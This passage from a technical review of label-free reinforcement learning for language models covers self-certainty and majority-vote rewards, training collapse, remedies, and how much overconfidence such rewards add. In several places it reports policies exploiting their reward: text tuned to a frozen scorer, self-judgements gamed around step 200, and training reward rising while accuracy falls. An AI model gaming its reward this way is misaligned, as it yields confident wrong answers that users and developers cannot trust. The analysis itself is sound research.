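| Qwen3-1.7B | 80 | 53.2% | 66.5% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 80 | 52.2% | 57.9% | 78.8% |

Both Qwen3 models started at about 59%, so rewarding low token entropy raised their scores substantially, while rewarding self-certainty lowered them. Some of the improvement may come from responses finishing within the length limit. Still, the results show that self-certainty is not always the safest reward.

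### Training on single problems and small sets

To see whether label-free training corrects mistakes, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 problems from MATH500. The reward was the average log-probability per token, and each run lasted 100 epochs with eight rollouts at a time. Training changed the model's greedy answer, the one it gives when it always chooses the most likely next token, from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model only became more certain of its initial answer, right or wrong.

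Training on one problem can still improve answers to others. In six further runs, He and colleagues chose training problems on which the highest-reward rollout was usually wrong. The model became more certain of these wrong answers, but its answers to two problems it had not trained on changed from wrong to right.

A similar transfer may explain how majority-vote training can exceed the original vote's accuracy. On AIME 2024, a vote over 1,024 responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right on 50.8% of questions. After the model was trained on the same 30 questions with the majority-vote reward, its single responses were right 68.1% of the time, a difference of about five questions. The sharpening theorem would predict about 51%, so some majority answers must have changed from wrong to right.

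Runs on small training sets also avoided collapse. He et al. trained on between 32 and 16,384 problems, always for 600 steps with 32 problems per step. Runs with 32 or 128 problems remained stable, while those with 512 or more collapsed. When they repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems using three random seeds, none of the 32-problem runs collapsed and all of the 512-problem runs did.

He et al. suggest that a model can memorize a few problems without changing its general behaviour. After 600 steps, the KL divergence from the starting model was about half as large in the run with 32 problems as in the run with 512. Shafayat et al. explain the stability of their own runs on test questions more directly. Once all rollouts for a problem agree, the majority vote produces no update, so training on a small set soon stops. A large set keeps supplying problems on which the rollouts still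 disagree.

Training on 32 problems whose majority answers were almost all wrong still improved accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. These gains cannot come from learning the right answers to the training problems. Better formatting is a plausible source, given the results for Qwen2.5-3B, but He and colleagues did not separate the effects of formatting and reasoning in this experiment.

### Differences between starting models

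The starting model strongly affects how long label-free training works. In He and colleagues' majority-vote runs, the reward accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B fell almost to zero by step 200. A model of the same size that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1 stayed above 80% throughout. Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40, while a fine-tuned version lasted longer before collapsing.

In both families, the base model started with higher entropy and collapsed sooner. These runs measured how long training remained stable, so they don't contradict the conclusion that label-free rewards work best when initial entropy is high, which concerns the size of the early gain. A model with many formatting errors can gain quickly and still collapse early.

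Across seven models from three families, those that took longer to collapse under majority-vote training also gained more from training with labels. He et al. propose using the step at which a model collapses to predict how much it would gain from labels. With settings chosen to speed up the collapse, this test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than training all seven models with labels.

Pretraining in the relevant subject may account for much of the difference between models. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained Qwen and Llama models with few problems, with wrong labels, and with rewards computed from the model's own outputs. Qwen models improved on new questions under all three conditions in mathematics and science, where they had extensive pretraining, but not on graph puzzles. Llama models did not improve under all three conditions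 in any of the three subjects.

The experiment with wrong labels suggests why. When at least half of the labels were wrong, Llama's accuracy on new maths questions got worse, but its reward during training hardly changed. It had fitted the wrong labels almost as easily as the right ones. Rahman and colleagues found that Llama often reached rewarded answers through reasoning that did not support them. After further pretraining on mathematics and fine-tuning on written-out reasoning, Llama-3.2-3B improved under all three conditions.

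Llama can still improve without labels. In the Intuitor experiments, training with self-certainty as the reward raised the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH from 43.6% to 47.6%, while training with labels raised it to 49.4%.

### Ways to prevent the collapse

One remedy is to take the majority vote only once, before training. Shafayat and colleagues generated answers with the starting model and used the most common answer to each problem as its label throughout training. The run stayed stable and reached about the same accuracy as a run with updated votes.

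This result is compatible with the scorer experiment, in which freezing caused the failure, because the researchers froze different things. A frozen scorer still assigns a score to any text, so the policy can search for text that scores well. With stored answers, the policy earns the reward only by giving the answer stored for that problem. Those answers differ between problems, so repeating one answer everywhere no longer works.

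Training on easier problems also helped. Shafayat and colleagues trained on the easiest third of DAPO for three passes (about 1,090 steps), well beyond the point where accuracy peaked on the full set. Accuracy did not collapse, and it reached a level comparable to label-based training on all the problems. They selected the easy problems either by the starting model's success rate, which requires labels, or by the share of votes for the most common answer, which does not. Early stopping also worked, but it required labels for about 1% of the problems to identify the peak.

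Labels and self-certainty can also be combined. When Zhao and colleagues averaged the advantages from the two rewards, Qwen2.5-3B scored 63.2% on MATH500, slightly below the 63.6% for labels alone. One pass with self-certainty followed by one pass with labels gave 67.2%, compared with 64.4% for two passes with labels. This 2.8-point gain is 14 questions out of 500 in a single run, so it could be due to chance.

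Another option is to base the reward on the model's own check of its answer instead of its certainty. He et al. tried this on Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Checking a solution is much easier than finding one. The model wrote a solution, judged it in response to a second prompt, and received the judgement as its reward. Accuracy on new puzzles rose higher with this reward than with a log-probability reward for both Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base.

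Around step 200, the judgements became less accurate as the policy began to exploit them, but their accuracy then recovered while the share of correct solutions kept rising. The method depends on how well the model follows the checking instructions. It worked with both checking prompts on the instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, which improved from above 60% to over 80%, but with only one prompt on the base version.

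## How much overconfidence self-certainty adds

Label-based training also makes a model more confident, so a rise in confidence under a self-certainty reward shows little by itself. Excess overconfidence is the rise in confidence minus accuracy under label-free training, less the same rise under label-based training. With c for average confidence, a for accuracy and 0 for the starting model, it is

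$$E = \bigl[(c_{\text{free}} - a_{\text{free}}) - (c_0 - a_0)\bigr] - \bigl[(c_{\text{label}} - a_{\text{label}}) - (c_0 - a_0)\bigr]$$

If both runs start from the same model, the starting values cancel:

$$E = (c_{\text{free}} - c_{\text{label}}) + (a_{\text{label}} - a_{\text{free}})$$

The excess can therefore come from higher confidence than labels produce, lower accuracy, or both. Suppose a model starts with 70% confidence and 60% accuracy. Training with labels brings it to 90% confidence and 80% accuracy, while training with self-certainty brings it to 95% confidence and 75% accuracy. Overconfidence stays at 10 points with labels and rises to 20 with self-certainty. Of the 10-point excess, 5 points come from higher confidence and 5 from lower accuracy.

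### Conditions for a clean measurement

The two runs should use the same starting model, training problems, number of steps and update rule, including the clipping limits and the number of updates per batch. Confidence should be measured in the same way for both models, on the same test questions, using a measure that neither run used as a reward.

Researchers should compare the models at equal accuracy as well as after equal training steps, because the excess overconfidence after equal steps includes any accuracy that the label-free model failed to gain. Matching the models on accuracy leaves only the difference in confidence.

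Some measures of confidence are already near their maximum after label-based training, so another reward can't raise them much. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, label-based training alone raised token-based confidence above 0.98, so another reward could add less than 0.02. Stated confidence was also close to 100% after label-based training on HotpotQA. Nearly all of any additional overconfidence on these measures has to come from lower accuracy. Agreement among samples usually starts much lower, so it can differ more between rewards.

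### Intuitor's certainty on MATH500

The closest direct evidence for self-certainty comes from Zhao and colleagues, who compared the self-certainty scores on MATH500 of models trained with labels and models trained with Intuitor. Both kinds of training raised the average score, and Intuitor raised it more.

They also used the Mann–Whitney U test to measure how well the scores separated correct answers from wrong ones. The test ranks all responses by score and checks whether the correct ones tend to rank higher. Dividing the U statistic by the number of correct–wrong pairs gives AUROC, a measure of discrimination. The Intuitor model had the lowest p-value and the largest effect size, so its certainty separated correct from wrong answers best.

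A model's confidence can separate correct from incorrect answers well even when the model is severely overconfident. Zhao and colleagues do not report expected calibration error (ECE), so the result does not show that the model is well calibrated.

The test also favours Intuitor, because it uses the score that Intuitor, unlike the label-trained model, was trained to raise. A comparison based on agreement among samples would be fairer.

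Still, the reward's direct effect does not fully explain the result. Intuitor compares the scores of several responses to the same problem, while the test compared scores across problems, using one response for each. Training somehow made the scores a better guide to which problems the model had solved. This improvement may not last, because accuracy declined in other self-certainty runs.

### The part that comes from accuracy

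Accuracy results give a minimum for the excess if the label-free model is at least as confident as the label-trained one. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, trained three models on the MATH problems with different rewards. The table shows how many percentage points each label-free model scored below the label-trained one:

| Model | Self-certainty, MATH500 | Self-certainty, average of nine tests | Majority vote, MATH500 | Majority vote, average of nine tests |
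|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 11.3 | 5.8 | 8.7 | 2.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 5.1 | 3.1 | −0.9 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.6 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 2.5 |

With self-certainty as the reward, lower accuracy alone would add about 3 to 11 points of overconfidence on MATH500. The final models from runs that collapsed late in training could be more overconfident than this, because Ye and colleagues report the best checkpoint for those runs.

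The paper's method, OM-GRPO, also uses no labels, but its average accuracy was within 0.7 points of label-based training for all three models. It rewards common answers but blocks updates to the answer tokens, so training can make an answer more likely only by changing the reasoning that leads to it.

The part of the excess overconfidence that comes from accuracy can be negative early in training. In Zhao and colleagues' Qwen2.5-3B runs, the self-certainty model was more accurate on GSM8K than the comparison model at step 10 and less accurate at step 58. If the two models had been equally confident, the self-certainty model's excess overconfidence would have gone from −5.3 to +3.4 points.

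### Agreement minus accuracy

In majority-vote training, the average reward equals the average agreement among rollouts. Subtracting the accuracy of single rollouts from this reward gives a second estimate of overconfidence.

The cleanest comparison is in Wilson, Huang and Huang's *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026). They trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice from the same checkpoint, once with labels and once with majority votes. Both runs used the same 256 problems at each step, with 16 rollouts per problem, clip-higher and two updates per step.

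| Reward | Agreement minus accuracy, start | Agreement minus accuracy, later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.09 | 0.15 | +0.06 |
| Labels | 0.09 | 0.09 to 0.10 | 0 to +0.01 |

The excess is therefore 5 to 6 points. Accuracy on the training problems was nearly the same in both runs through step 15, so they also meet the equal-accuracy condition up to that point. The majority-vote run's token entropy rose sharply after step 15, so checking for low entropy would again have given no warning.

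This measure counts only problems where the most common answer is wrong. In the eight-rollout example, half the rollouts give the wrong answer 15 and a quarter give the correct answer 12, so agreement exceeds accuracy by 0.25. If four rollouts had instead given 12 and the other four had each given a different answer, the gap would be zero, even though the model would be underconfident in its most common answer.

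Comparing agreement with the accuracy of the most common answer captures both cases. For the label-based run, Wilson and colleagues report these values, counting only responses with a readable answer:

| Step | Agreement | Most common answer correct | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.2% | 34.4% | +3.8 points |
| 10 | 42.0% | 39.8% | +2.2 points |
| 20 | 51.1% | 31.6% | +19.5 points |
| 26 | 54.8% | 36.7% | +18.1 points |

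By this measure, label-based training itself increased overconfidence by about 14 points. Accuracy varies by a few points by chance because each step uses only 256 problems, but agreement rises steadily. So the baseline for excess overconfidence can be close to zero or quite large, even when both measures use agreement.

Wilson and colleagues do not give the same series for the majority-vote run, but their MATH500 results can be roughly compared. At step 20, the most common of 64 answers was correct on 84.5% of problems after label-based training and on 77.2% after majority-vote training. If each model's answers agreed equally often, majority-vote training would add about 7 points of overconfidence. It would add more if the majority-vote model's answers agreed more often.

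### What longer majority-vote runs imply

These runs lasted only 26 steps. For longer ones, reward accuracy, the share of rollouts that receive the same reward from the vote as from labels, can set a limit on overconfidence. On a problem with a wrong majority answer, let s be the share of rollouts that give this answer and p the share that are correct. The vote assigns the wrong reward to a share s + p of the rollouts, while agreement exceeds accuracy by s − p. Averaged over all problems,

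$$\text{agreement} - \text{accuracy} \le 1 - \text{reward accuracy}$$

In the eight-rollout example, the left side is 0.25 and the right side is 0.75. The two sides become equal when no correct rollouts remain on the problems with wrong majority answers.

*Checking the Checkers* reports that reward accuracy fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps in one of He and colleagues' majority-vote runs. Overconfidence was therefore at most 20 points at the start and at most 52 at the end. It was probably close to 52 points at the end, because by then most rollouts for a problem tend to agree and few correct ones remain. If so, overconfidence rose by more than 30 points.

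The review also describes a run in which rollout accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the training reward rose. If that reward was agreement with the majority vote, the gap between agreement and accuracy grew by more than 41 points. Neither result includes the change in overconfidence when training with labels, so these figures measure the total rise in overconfidence, not how much more it rose than it would have with labels.

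### From majority vote to self-certainty

Findings by Wilson and colleagues suggest that the estimates from majority voting may be too low for self-certainty. They compared the direction in which each reward initially moves a model's parameters with the direction when the reward comes from labels. The cosine between the two directions is 1 when they are the same and 0 when they are unrelated. After they corrected for sampling noise, the cosine was about 1 for majority voting in all five models, and it ranged from 0.54 to 0.99 for Intuitor's reward. When they also controlled for response length, the cosine for Intuitor's reward was 0.94 to 0.97 in the Qwen models and 0.76 to 0.79 in the Llama models.

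Wilson and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of error each reward introduces. Wrong majority answers differ from problem to problem, so their effects on the shared parameters mostly cancel out. Self-certainty favours confident responses on every problem, so its errors add up. However, the difference in direction could also concern style or length, so it does not necessarily mean more overconfidence.

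When Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematics, training remained stable with the majority-vote reward but collapsed after about 200 steps with self-certainty. This ordering does not hold for every model, since self-certainty was one of the most stable rewards in experiments by He and colleagues.

### A confidence reward that improved calibration

A reward based on certainty can also improve calibration. van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, proposed such a method, RLSF, which works as follows:

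1. A frozen copy of the model starts ten responses to each question with its ten most likely first tokens and completes them greedily.
2. For each token of the final answer, the method subtracts the probability of the second most likely token from that of the most likely one. The average difference is the response's confidence.
3. Responses with higher confidence count as better. The resulting pairs train either a reward model, which then guides reinforcement learning with PPO, or the policy directly, using direct preference optimization (DPO).

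They measured the ECE of token probabilities and also trained some models with a reward model based on human preferences. Each entry shows accuracy, then ECE:

| Model and test | Before | RLSF with PPO | RLSF with DPO | Human-preference reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MultiArith | 79.4%, 0.208 | 78.1%, 0.184 | 71.6%, 0.251 | 74.1%, 0.232 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 53.7%, 0.429 | 58.6%, 0.419 | 50.7%, 0.382 | 46.8%, 0.512 |
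| Gemma 2 2B, MultiArith | 98.1%, 0.074 | 98.8%, 0.078 | 96.1%, 0.105 | 97.8%, 0.127 |
| Gemma 2 2B, GSM8K | 85.6%, 0.122 | 88.1%, 0.125 | 84.7%, 0.174 | 82.4%, 0.178 |
| Gemma 2 2B, ARC Easy | 97.0%, 0.161 | 97.0%, 0.051 | 97.1%, 0.188 | |
| Phi-2, CommonsenseQA | 54.5%, 0.251 | 61.1%, 0.196 | 59.8%, 0.309 | |

With PPO, expected calibration error (ECE) fell in four of six cases and rose slightly in the other two. With DPO, it rose in five of six cases. PPO also gave a lower ECE than the human-preference reward in all four comparisons.

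The largest improvement, on ARC Easy, came from the reward raising confidence that had been too low. Accuracy was 97.0%, so confidence could exceed it by at most 3 points on average, and underconfidence therefore accounted for at least 0.13 of the initial ECE of 0.161. Average confidence must have risen from at most 87% to at least 92%.

If Phi-2 was overconfident in every bin, its higher accuracy explains the improvement. Its average confidence would then have stayed near 80% with PPO, while its accuracy rose by almost 7 points. With DPO, its average confidence would have risen to 91%.

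RLSF therefore shows that a certainty reward does not always worsen calibration, but it does not estimate how much overconfidence such a reward adds. Its comparison model learned from human preferences rather than checked answers. The frozen model also ranked the responses only once, so rising confidence during training could not affect the ranking. Van Niekerk and colleagues warn that the method may reinforce errors a model is already confident about.

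### An idealized limit

To see how large the excess could become if training continued to its limit, suppose a model answers 100 problems and its most common answer is right on 60. On another 25, its most common answer is wrong, but the model sometimes finds the correct one, so training with labels can correct it. On the last 15, the model never finds the correct answer.

Majority-vote training drives confidence to 1.00 on every problem. If the majority answers never change, accuracy ends at 0.60 and overconfidence at 0.40.

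Label-based training reaches full confidence and accuracy on 85 of the 100 problems. The other 15 produce no updates of their own. If the model's confidence on those 15 stays at 0.7, its average confidence is 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.955, and its overconfidence is about 0.11. If training on the other problems raises confidence on those 15 to 0.95, overconfidence is about 0.14. Self-certainty therefore adds 0.30 more overconfidence than label-based training in the first case and 0.26 more in the second.

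More generally, let k be the share of correctable problems, n the share that the model never solves, and q its confidence on those after training with labels. The limiting excess is

$$E = k + n(1-q)$$

Most of the excess comes from the correctable problems. Holding q at 0.95 and changing the starting model gives:

| Right / correctable / never right | Overconfidence, majority vote | Overconfidence, labels | Excess |
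|---|---|---|---|
| 60 / 25 / 15 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| 85 / 10 / 5 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 60 / 5 / 35 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| 20 / 40 / 40 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.42 |

The first and third models start with the same accuracy and end with the same overconfidence under majority voting, but their excess overconfidence differs almost fourfold. Labels help the third model only a little because it rarely finds the correct answers it is missing.

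In real training, majority answers do change. Wilson and colleagues followed 134 of the hardest MATH500 problems, none of them used in training. By step 20 of the majority-vote run, 13 of 66 wrong majority answers had become right, and 3 of 68 right ones had become wrong. At these rates, accuracy in the first example would rise from 0.60 to about 0.65, and the excess would fall from 0.26 to about 0.21. In a full collapse, the model also fails problems it used to solve, and the excess can exceed the limit in the table.

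### Starting model, test questions and stopping time

Overconfidence depends heavily on the starting model. In He and colleagues' majority-vote runs, reward accuracy limits overconfidence on the training problems to less than 20 points for the 1.5B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Reward accuracy for Qwen2.5-1.5B fell almost to zero, so its overconfidence was close to 100 points if its rollouts mostly agreed by then.

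Harder questions leave more room for overconfidence. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study in which the majority answer was wrong on 26% of MATH500 problems and 73% of AIME 2024 problems. If training brought agreement to 100% without changing these answers, overconfidence would reach 26 percentage points on MATH500 and 73 on AIME 2024.

Measured overconfidence also depends on whether researchers use the training problems or new ones. In a run by He and colleagues on 32 problems whose majority answers were almost all wrong, the votes converged, and none was correct after step 100. Overconfidence on those problems must therefore have approached 100 points, even though accuracy on other tests improved.

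Stopping training early can prevent most of this potential overconfidence. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment by Zuo and colleagues in which only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start, but 92% of the rewards were. Agreement therefore exceeded accuracy by at most 8 points, because the wrong answers were still widely scattered. If training had made every rollout give the initial majority answer, agreement would have exceeded accuracy by 63 points.
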